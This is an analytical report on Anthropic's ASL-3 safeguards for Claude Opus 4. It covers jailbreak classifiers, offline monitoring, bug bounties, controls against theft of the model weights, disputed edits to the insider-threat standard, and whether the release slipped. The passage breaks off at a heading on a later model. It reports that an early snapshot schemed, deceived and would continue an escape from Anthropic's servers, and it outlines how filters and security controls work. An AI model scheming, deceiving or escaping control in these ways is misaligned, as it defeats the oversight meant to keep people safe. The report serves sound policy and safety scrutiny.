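Anthropic's Deployment Safeguards Report assumes that a novice trying to build a weapon must ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once, or for only three days, is of little use. Anthropic therefore aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to shorten how long each one works, without expecting the filters to stop everything. It expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

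That estimate depends on noticing jailbreaks quickly. To do this, Anthropic used offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. They cannot block an answer, but they can use more time and computing power than a filter that runs during the conversation. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. A skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour at the top reward.

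Repair was the fastest part of the system. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though putting the new classifier into service can take days. To test the method, the company split its earlier attack data by date, trained a classifier on variations of the first half and tested it on the second. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. The share of advanced biology questions wrongly blocked in a test set rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, so each repair of this kind may block slightly more legitimate biology questions. Anthropic thought that more harmless training examples would correct this.

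It allowed 1 to 10 days for most repairs, and weeks to months when an attack exposed a design flaw. The redesign that Cunningham and colleagues describe was one of the slower repairs.

Some customers do work that the filters would block, such as legitimate research on pathogens, so Anthropic exempted approved customers from particular filters only and continued to monitor their use. Its staff vetted each organisation by hand, checking that it was genuine, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. This process needed little new technology, but each application takes staff time.

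Before the launch, Anthropic tested the finished filters mainly with automated attacks. The filters blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts made by applying known techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. On attacks that had succeeded in earlier testing, they scored 98.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for the version that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. These results are encouraging, but the two long rounds of human testing had used different filters. Anthropic deployed smaller ones, which it had tuned to refuse less. Human attackers did test ASL-3 filters in the pre-launch bug bounty. The bounty and other testing revealed a few effective jailbreaks, all of which Anthropic said it could fix.

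### Getting the whole company to take part

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, attributes much of the effort to coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve Claude, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions had been blocked and decide on requests for exemptions. Each group had its own managers, priorities, and opinion of what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer followed decisions across the company and met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work.

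Anthropic also had to work with its cloud partners to ensure that the same filters and rules applied on every platform. Customers can reach Claude through Google's Vertex and Amazon's Bedrock as well as directly from Anthropic, and an attacker would choose the platform with the weakest protection. The filters ran consistently across platforms at launch, but Anthropic acknowledged in its activation report that monitoring and repair worked somewhat differently on some of them.

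Anthropic had already written in its May 2024 progress report that the number of connected projects required a high level of central coordination, and that strong executive support had been essential.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy, and that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. He has a stake in this judgment because he helped run the process. But he also says he is quite uncertain whether the result was worth the effort, and someone defending his own project would have little reason to volunteer that doubt.

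Another developer can now read how to build the classifiers and skip most of the experiments. A published method helps much less with fitting them into the developer's own products, persuading its departments and negotiating with its partners, so this work may matter more for lead times than the research.

### Security

To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Most were already standard at other security-conscious companies, such as encryption, hardware login keys, automatic alerts and decoy systems that reveal an intruder. Anthropic could copy these from existing standards, but applying them to how people worked took time. The company warned in May 2024 that ASL-3 would change "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows", and its security team put a good deal of effort into working with researchers to keep the new rules from slowing them down too much.

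Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the model weights must identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Taking over one employee's account is therefore not enough to get the weights. Anthropic had written about the idea in July 2023, was implementing it in May 2024, and reported it in use in May 2025. The technology is simple, and it helped that the company's engineers and researchers already reviewed one another's work routinely, so asking a colleague for approval did not feel new.

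Software allowlisting lets staff computers run only programs on an approved list, so malicious software that someone installs by accident will not start. Anthropic claimed only that, together with its other monitoring software, this stops less sophisticated malware. The company also tightened its rules on changes to sensitive code, requiring extra reviews for some changes and a cryptographic signature on each. It used Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers would not lose too much time to the new rules.

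The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that a low limit makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to send out, which gives the defenders time to notice. (Anthropic published neither the size of its weights nor its limit.) A low limit is hard to set because a company's systems also send out large amounts of data for legitimate reasons. Anthropic had to find out where all of this traffic went before it could set one, and it found that knowledge useful for detecting intruders as well.

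Karnofsky is less satisfied with security than with the filters. He writes that the policy prompted a concerted effort and that the company got better at security in general. But he has mixed feelings about how heavily the effort focused on a few measures, especially the outbound limits, and says people were confused about what the ASL-3 security standard was meant to achieve. That confusion may have taken up some of the 20 months.

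In May 2024 around 8 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related areas, and the company expected the share to grow. But a year later it was 5.2 per cent, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range the policy had anticipated. The drop suggests that other departments grew faster than security in the year before the launch. It does not prove that the security effort shrank, because a growing company can hire more security staff while their share falls, and Anthropic may have counted differently in the two years.

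### The plan and the result

Most of what Anthropic described in October 2024 existed in some form by May 2025. The plans were not binding, and they were detailed enough to compare with the result:

| Safeguard | Plan of October 2024 | State in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Check questions and answers as they appear, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Running, for biological weapons only |
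| Offline monitoring | A cheap model scans conversations and a stronger one studies the suspicious ones | Running, with some technical differences between platforms |
| Rapid response | Retrain the classifiers, refer hard cases to people, share warnings with partners | Retraining within days to weeks, with bounties and outside firms to find jailbreaks |
| Exemptions | Several levels of access after stricter checks on partners | Manual vetting, then exemption from particular filters |
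| Access to weights | Approval by more than one person, for a limited time | In use |
| Software on staff computers | Approved programs only, on every machine | Allowlisting in use |
| Limits on outbound data | Not in the plan | Preliminary version in use |

The largest gap was in the classifiers. Anthropic had planned its filters for all four kinds of weapon, but it disclosed in a footnote to the activation report that they dealt "exclusively" with biological ones at first. It was considering whether to extend them. For the other three kinds, Anthropic relied on the model's ordinary training to refuse, which was part of ASL-2. The company worried most about biological weapons, so it had reason to begin there. Another reason may have been how much refusals rose with the broader list. Still, it is odd that Anthropic publicly tested chemical-weapons filters for a week in February and then launched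 without any.

The outbound limits were incomplete, probably because they were the newest of the major security measures. Anthropic had not mentioned them in its first policy or in the October plans. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and expected only "over time" to reach the point where a thief could hardly get the weights out unnoticed. Two-party control and allowlisting, which had the longest history, were the most mature measures at launch.

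Anthropic's next steps also included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception is a case that the company has excused from a rule, such as a particular machine or employee. Every large organisation has some, but thieves look for them. Anthropic did not say how many there were or which controls they affected, so outsiders can tell little from the figure of more than 100 controls about how well the weights were protected. Anthropic also planned further work on insider threats, the part of the standard it had narrowed eight days before the launch.

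The 20 months and the 87 days both end on the day Anthropic declared the safeguards ready, with these gaps still in place. The lead time would have been longer if the outbound limits had needed to be tight or the filters had needed to cover all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic published nothing at the launch that shows how much longer.

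## Did the safeguards meet the standard, or was the standard changed to fit?

Anthropic edited its policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Version 2.1, dated 31 March, dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before Anthropic's models reached the current one. Version 2.2, dated 14 May, narrowed the group of Anthropic employees that ASL-3 security had to stop. Both edits made the policy easier to comply with, and the second came eight days before Anthropic announced that it had complied. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic needed either edit to release the model.

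### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to working one level ahead. It would "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", meaning before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It would then always have rules for its next model without having to write them for every level at the start.

In version 2.1 Anthropic replaced this with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the old approach "would add unnecessary complexity" because thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. This is fair, since a model could need ASL-4 protection for weapons and much less for something else. But the change also set a later deadline, because Anthropic had to keep the old promise before training went further,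 whereas it could do the new work while it was already upgrading the safeguards.

On launch day, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had released a model it treated as ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4, as it had promised to do. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. This was only a partial answer, because Anthropic's changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under version 2.1, more than five months after that revision.

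Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. An employee made the same point in an online comment, calling Lovely's claim false and naming CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the thresholds. The employee was right about CBRN-4, but AI R&D-4, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, required only ASL-3 security. ASL-4 security began at AI R&D-5.

Lovely accepted that the thresholds existed but noted that the new policy lacked the "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had also promised. Anthropic had tests for CBRN-4 by the launch and reported the results. But it had not committed in the policy, before training, to what result would count as a warning, and it had said very little about the ASL-4 safeguards. Lovely was therefore right that Anthropic had not fully kept its original promise, though the company had done more of the work than the article's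 opening suggests.

The 2023 deadline depended on a model triggering the tests, not on a finding that the model was dangerous. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it never determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but under those terms that defence is weak.

Lovely also objected to how Anthropic disclosed the change. On its public page of policy updates, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Readers could find the removal only in the documents linked from that page. When Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it this way, the spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and cited the approval process, which involves the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely pointed out that the Trust seemed to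 be behind schedule. It was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in all.

### The footnote on insiders

The May edit changed one footnote in the ASL-3 Security Standard. The earlier wording dated from October 2024, and Anthropic had kept it in version 2.1.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March) | Version 2.2 (14 May) |
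|---|---|---|
| Risk to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights" |

Anthropic's old wording explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new wording excluded insiders who met either condition, and it defined "sophisticated" by access to the systems that process the model weights rather than by skill. An engineer of average ability therefore counted as sophisticated if they could request even temporary access. The standard still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, but it now excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

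Anthropic had narrowed the list of attackers before. In 2023 it wanted security good enough that even states could not steal the weights "without significant expense", but in October 2024 it excluded states that target it specifically. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) criticized the revised security standard as closer to a set of themes than a firm commitment. A reader replied that it was at least much clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to stop. If the reader was right, Anthropic changed the firmest part of the standard when it revised the list in May 2025.

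Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It said the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. For automated research, it argued that the main danger is AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not depend on theft.

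The argument about weapons is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private. But a thief could publish them, and Anthropic cannot fix a published model the way it can fix a jailbreak. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also objected that people may steal a valuable model for reasons other than weapons, and that copies could then spread widely.

The argument that theft is not the main danger at AI R&D-4 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, since Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard at that level, along with a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Greenblatt thought that theft did matter there, because a model that can do a junior researcher's work would also speed up whoever stole it. ASL-3 security would have to suffice until a model reached AI R&D-5, which Greenblatt thought might not happen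 until AI was making research about five times faster.

How much the edit weakened security depends on how many employees it exempted. Anthropic did not publish a number or explain what "systems that process model weights" covers. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase might include anyone whose access to the weights isn't limited to a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. In that case, the exemption could also weaken protection against criminal gangs, which were still in scope, because outsiders often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights reduces this risk but does not remove it.

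### Had Anthropic been out of compliance?

The day after the launch, Greenblatt argued from the timing of the edit that Anthropic's security probably met only the new standard. Greenblatt reasoned that Anthropic had no obvious reason to lower the old standard if its security already met it when the company could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold, and so needed ASL-3. If so, Anthropic may have breached its policy before 14 May.

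Greenblatt did not claim to have proved this and listed several ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- Its measures met the old standard for a time but were too costly to keep up. It could, for example, have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until it changed the policy.
- A late security review that the standard did not require found a weakness, and Anthropic relied on temporary measures until the edit.
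- Anthropic decided only after 14 May that it could not rule out the threshold. Greenblatt hoped this was not the case, because putting off the tests until a lower standard was in force would be especially bad.

Another innocent explanation is possible. The policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer settle ambiguous wording themselves and clarify it in the next update. "Most insider risk" is ambiguous, and either of them could have read it as excluding staff with access to the weights. Version 2.2 would then only have put that reading in writing. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the old text had "explicitly" excluded only the narrower group.

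Staff disagreed about what the standard meant. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that some people thought Anthropic was trying to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he calls "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this lower bar, and would do so even without the limits on outbound data, but he doesn't consider it very ambitious.

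The old footnote is closer to the higher target, because it excluded only the most capable agents of a state. If Karnofsky is right about what Anthropic could achieve in the time, Greenblatt is probably right to suspect that Anthropic's security did not meet the old wording, taken at face value, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may still not have broken its policy, because it could have used interim measures or relied on its own, more lenient reading.

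Greenblatt thought a temporary weakness in this model's security was not a big deal, and that other companies had worse safeguards for models about as likely to be dangerous. The larger concern was that the public had to take Anthropic's word for its compliance, and that reliance would matter much more with more dangerous models.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Six months later the new footnote caused a second dispute. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and on 18 November 2025 it announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. The same day Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), that this arrangement broke the policy.

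The ASL-3 Security Standard covers "corporate espionage teams". Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at a cloud company ordered such a team to steal the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude and, if competent, could probably extract them. Most of the measures described in Anthropic's own paper on protecting models inside a data centre were not yet standard practice. Habryka thought an attempt unlikely, with about a 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year. But the policy promised protection against this class of attackers regardless of how likely they were to attack.

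Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka's summary of a brief later message, Clinton said the May edit dealt with the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky agreed that the scenario was out of scope. On this reading, a cloud company's employees also count as insiders, and those with access to the right systems count as sophisticated insiders.

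Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people about the wording, and none outside Anthropic had understood "insider" this way. Karnofsky supported his reading with a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency but conceded that the reading might be idiosyncratic. He was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought it was enough to keep out "most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic's policy defines ASL-2 security in almost the same words. So one of the people who worked most closely on the policy seems to have believed that this threat needed little more protection than Anthropic had already promised under ASL-2.

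Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people counted as "sophisticated insiders". Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he had always taken the term to mean people with such access, and that he had asked around but still did not know why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Habryka replied that this narrower meaning would no longer exclude most data-centre staff, which would put Anthropic back in breach.

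Commenters also disagreed about whether they could actually steal the weights. One pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can reach customers' data. An outside security firm had examined the system and found no gap. Habryka answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Neither the technical argument nor the meaning of the footnote was settled, but Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version.

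### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare versions of the policy because Anthropic publishes each one with its date, along with marked-up copies of several. This is how critics could identify the changes so soon after the launch. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, the ninth version in under three years. But Williams and Freund note that in the 2026 rewrite Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections as a minimum at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

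Anyone with an account can test some of the deployment safeguards by attacking the filters. Habryka believes that someone can get past practically any model's safeguards with about ten hours' work, but acknowledges that Anthropic may still have met its ASL-3 commitments on jailbreaks.

Security is much harder to check from outside. The public cannot see how many employees may request access to the weights, which exceptions to the controls remain, or when Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The yearly outside review the policy called for would not settle these questions, because Anthropic limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

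Anthropic has reported some of its own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced a set of placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of certain tests.
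- In one field, it did not design its tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

All four shortfalls were minor, and a company intent on hiding breaches would be unlikely to have published them. But in three cases Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the policy. It doubled the interval between tests, reworded the ambiguous passage and dropped the fixed margin. Each change had a sensible justification, as the insider edit did. However, Anthropic mentioned no shortfall in the entry for version 2.2, so readers cannot tell whether none existed or the edit removed one.

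In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. A developer that writes its own standard can avoid both by lowering the standard to match the safeguards it has. This affects any measurement of how long safeguards delay a release, because the slip is the lead time minus the warning time, and the lead time depends on how strict the standard is. If the old footnote would have taken another six months to satisfy, for example, editing it could eliminate a six-month slip without improving security. The same edit would also open the training gate, which depended on security alone.

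An on-time release is weak evidence that the safeguards were ready, unless the standard stayed fixed while the developer worked towards it. Lawmakers could keep the standard fixed by holding each model to the rules in force when its testing began. Under that rule, Anthropic could have narrowed the insider requirement for its next model, but not for one it was about to release.

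## Did the release of Claude Opus 4 slip?

No published evidence shows that ASL-3 delayed Claude Opus 4. Anthropic mentioned no delay in its launch-day announcement, its activation report, the system card's description of how it approves releases, or its February 2026 post assessing the whole policy. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, TIME's exclusive report on the launch, Perrigo called it the policy's first real test but reported no delay either. Axios, in *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), quoted the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike as saying "we had to turn on additional safety mitigations", which implies that the safeguards were required but not that they delayed the release.

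This silence leaves open whether the model had to wait for its safeguards, because the launch date would look the same either way.

### Why the launch date cannot settle it

A slip is the time by which a release is late because its safeguards are not ready. It depends on the lead time and on the warning time, which starts on the same day but runs until the company would otherwise have released the model:

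slip = max(0, lead time − warning time)

Any slip in the release depends only on when the safeguards were ready and when the model was ready, and Anthropic published neither date. It makes no difference here whether Anthropic's preparations took 87 days or 20 months, because the time to each date is counted from the same start.

The table counts from 24 February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The dates of 8 May are invented for illustration.

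| Safeguards ready | Model otherwise ready | Lead time | Warning time | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 22 May | 73 days | 87 days | 0 |
| 22 May | 22 May | 87 days | 87 days | 0 |
| 22 May | 8 May | 87 days | 73 days | 14 days |

Counting from September 2023 instead would add 524 days to every lead time and warning time but would not change the slips. In all three cases, the public would have seen the model and its safeguards go live together on 22 May. This was almost inevitable, because the release gate prevents the model from being released before its safeguards, and filters meant for Claude Opus 4 have no customer traffic to filter until the model is on sale.

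A remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helps narrow down when the safeguards were ready. In May, before the launch, he told Perrigo that "we really don't want to impact customers". Anthropic was still finalising its safety measures at the time, so they were ready at some point between the start of May and the launch, 66 to 87 days after 24 February. They were finished at most three weeks before the model, and may not have been finished before it at all. Kaplan's remark sounds as if he knew that finishing them late could delay the product.

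People use "delay" to mean at least three things: a company moves a public date, holds back a finished model, or takes staff or computing power away from other work. The evidence on each is different.

### A public date that moved

Anthropic never announced a release date for Claude Opus 4, so it could not have missed a public one. On 3 April, Anthropic (2025) invited developers to its first developer conference, to be held in San Francisco on 22 May, 49 days later. It promised workshops and a look at its product roadmap, but no new model.

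The closest thing to a public forecast was a report by the technology news site The Information. Parekh (2025), in the newsletter post *AI*, quoted it a few days before Google's developer conference, which was in the same week as Anthropic's. Two people who had used the new versions of Opus and Sonnet expected them "in the upcoming weeks", and the models were released within about a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic is reportedly testing Claude models that can fix their own mistakes* summarised the same report. The forecast was correct, but it was so late and vague that only a long delay could have proved it wrong.

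(One public timing did go wrong on launch day. TIME put its article up too early, took it down and reposted it at 9:45 in the morning, Pacific time. The article carried a time stamp of 6:45, which *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* put down to a mix-up over time zones.)

The conference plausibly explains the date. A company would want to present a new flagship model at its first developer conference, even if the model and the safeguards had both been ready two weeks earlier. In that case, Anthropic would not have released the model before 22 May, so the warning time would run to that date and the slip would be zero. But a fixed conference date also puts pressure on a company to declare its safeguards ready, and Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before the event.

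The best evidence that Claude Opus 4 was late in any sense is a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published three days before the launch. The profile also appeared on Bloomberg Law as *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Opus is Anthropic's most costly and powerful line of models, and the magazine reported that the company had fallen behind its projected timelines for new versions of that line.

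Bloomberg Businessweek did not blame the safeguards, though, and it reported the same problem at Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies were not preparing for ASL-3, so the cause is more likely one common to the industry, such as the difficulty or expense of training very large models. If Anthropic's next model was already late when the company chose ASL-3 for it, ASL-3 could have caused that delay only through the earlier research and security work.

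### A finished model held back

The model's training data limit how long the delay measured by the formula could have been. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on public web pages collected up to March 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time was a more recent cut-off than any other popular model had. Anthropic cannot have finished the model before collecting this data, and the launch came 82 days after 1 March and 52 days after 31 March. The cut-off does not show when work on the model began, because developers can add recent text late in training.

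Anthropic aimed to spend about a month on the comprehensive assessment of a new model. If that whole month came after training, a finished and tested Claude Opus 4 could have waited at most 52 days for release, or 22 days if the training data ran to the end of March. These limits are rough. The maximum wait could be longer because Anthropic tested snapshots while training continued, or shorter because it had to fine-tune the model after collecting the last of the data.

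The system card contains signs that the model itself was finished late. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed much of this to excessive obedience to harmful instructions. It needed several rounds of changes to bring the problem under control, including restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. The model would also usually continue an escape from Anthropic's servers once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic added a fix for this only "very late in training", and the behaviour largely survived into the released version, though Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat.

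Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It had also run the human trial of Claude Sonnet 4 on an earlier snapshot, and planned more testing. If both models had been finished many weeks before the filters were, Anthropic would have had time to repeat some of these tests. Staff may have had other reasons not to, but it seems more likely that they were short of time than that they were waiting for the filters. A model can also be late because of safety work unrelated to ASL-3. For example, Anthropic would have had to train out the obedience problem under ASL-2 as well.

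Claude Sonnet 4 offers a rough comparison because it did not need the new filters. Anthropic announced it alongside Claude Opus 4 in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025). If Sonnet 4 was finished and only the filters were delaying Opus 4, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 earlier. It did not, which suggests that something the two models shared, such as the conference or their training schedule, set the date.

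The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had to test Claude Sonnet 4 before clearing it for ASL-2, and because companies like to launch a family of products together. Anthropic might have held Sonnet 4 back to release it with Opus 4. If so, late safeguards would have delayed a model that did not need them, and the slip would have been worse than the formula implies.

### How much Anthropic's silence is worth

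Anthropic's leaders have talked openly about holding back other releases. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei told a podcast that the company chose not to release an early Claude in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race, and that the choice was "very commercially expensive".

In the Bloomberg Businessweek profile, Amodei also described a delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, senior safety staff warned that without the right safeguards the model might help people make biological weapons. Members of the Frontier Red Team, who were at a security conference, began testing it in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them that they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week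 they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a short delay that Amodei called "painful".

Amodei told this story to a reporter within weeks of the event, so the lack of any report of a similar delay to Claude Opus 4 makes a long delay less likely. It is only weak evidence against a short one. Both stories are flattering because Anthropic gives up money for caution in each, whereas a flagship held up by unfinished filters would suggest poor planning. Kaplan also told Perrigo he hoped that Anthropic could influence the rest of the industry by showing that it could constrain itself without an economic hit, and that hope gave him a reason to keep quiet about a two-week delay.

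The Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay does not count as a slip under the formula, because the model turned out not to need stronger safeguards and so had none to wait for. Anthropic spent the lost days finding this out. It avoided that kind of delay for Claude Opus 4 by deciding in advance to use ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, and nine months after the launch it had still not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Waiting for an answer would have taken far longer than any plausible slip, so the precautionary choice was probably also the fastest way to release the model.

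### Staff and computing power diverted from other work

ASL-3 took up staff time across Anthropic, and the filters used computing power that could have served customers. This may have delayed Claude Opus 4, but the slip formula would not include that delay. Suppose engineers would have finished the model on 8 May, but work on the safeguards delayed them until 22 May. If the safeguards were ready on 20 May, the warning time exceeds the lead time and the slip is zero, even though ASL-3 delayed the release by 14 days.

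Outsiders cannot estimate from what Anthropic has published how much, if at all, the ASL-3 work delayed Claude Opus 4. Any delay may have been small, since the security engineers and safeguards researchers would not otherwise have been training the model. The engineers who run Anthropic's serving systems are a likelier bottleneck, because both the filters and the new models needed them. New security rules could also have slowed researchers slightly each day without anyone recording a delay.

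Anthropic has publicly assessed the overall burden of ASL-3 only once, in February 2026, when it wrote that it had implemented the standard "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figure in money, staff time or days. The context makes the statement somewhat more credible. Anthropic was explaining why it was replacing its old commitments, and it warned that safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. A visible delay to a flagship model because of ASL-3 would have helped show how much a company can lose by acting alone, but Anthropic did not cite one. However, it also listed the feasibility of ASL-3 among the policy's successes in the same post, which gave it a reason to play down the burden.

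"Reasonable" could also cover a short delay. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year when Opus 4 launched, according to Perrigo, so two weeks of revenue came to about $77 million. A delay would have cost Anthropic only the extra sales from the new model, since customers could keep using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That loss would have been unwelcome but bearable for a company that had just raised billions of dollars.

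### What follows from the dates

The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with no publicly visible delay, and that if it held back a finished model at all, it did so for weeks rather than months. No slip seems more likely than a short one, mainly because the model seems to have been finished late and the conference explains the release date. But the evidence is too thin to rule out a slip of two or three weeks, and it does not support the broader claim that ASL-3 added no development time.

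Anthropic could have avoided a slip only by starting early. Despite its earlier work, it still needed 66 to 87 days after 24 February to finish the safeguards. If it had begun that last stretch only when tests failed to clear Claude Opus 4, say 30 days before the planned launch, and the work had taken just as long, the release would have slipped by 36 to 57 days.

Anthropic could settle most of the question by publishing two dates: the day the final version of Claude Opus 4 had passed every check except those for ASL-3, and the day the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the safeguards as sufficient. Publishing them would not help an attacker.

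## What happened when later models reached a threshold?

Anthropic alone decided when Claude Opus 4 was safe enough to sell. By the summer of 2026, American developers could no longer count on making the final decision themselves. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) described a de facto licensing system for AI models in the United States, based on a framework that the Trump administration had not published. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

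In the months between the launch of Claude Opus 4 and that article, several other models became capable enough to worry their developers or the government. OpenAI released one with new safeguards, apparently on schedule. Anthropic released another only to selected partners. The government held back others that their developers considered ready.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, 56 days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long research tasks. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk, a model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. This threshold is close to Anthropic's CBRN-3. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice such help, but treated it as High as a precaution, according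 to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

Anthropic had acted because its tests failed to clear the model. OpenAI instead argued that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High and each new one was slightly better, so a series of small steps could cross the threshold without any one of them looking important. The test results fit this argument. ChatGPT agent did about as well as its predecessor o3 on most biology tests, but better where it had to search many sources. On ten hard questions of that kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI's argument also exposes a weakness in clearing a model by comparing it with its predecessor, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4, because a developer that repeats the comparison often enough can end up well past the threshold.

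An internal advisory group recommended the High rating and then found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had worked on biological and chemical risks for more than a year, about as long as Anthropic seems to have needed for its classifiers. OpenAI's filters use a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology, then a slower reasoning model to decide whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

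Most of this was ready at launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI fixed all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing. It was also still building its programme for vetted scientists. OpenAI described its protections against theft of the weights in two short paragraphs and didn't specify which kinds of thief they should stop, so outsiders have even less to check than they had with Anthropic.

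OpenAI mentioned no delay, though as with Claude Opus 4, this does not rule out a short one. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same stated reason. The filters already existed by then, so any wait for them should have been shorter, because most of a safeguard's lead time comes with the first model that needs it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

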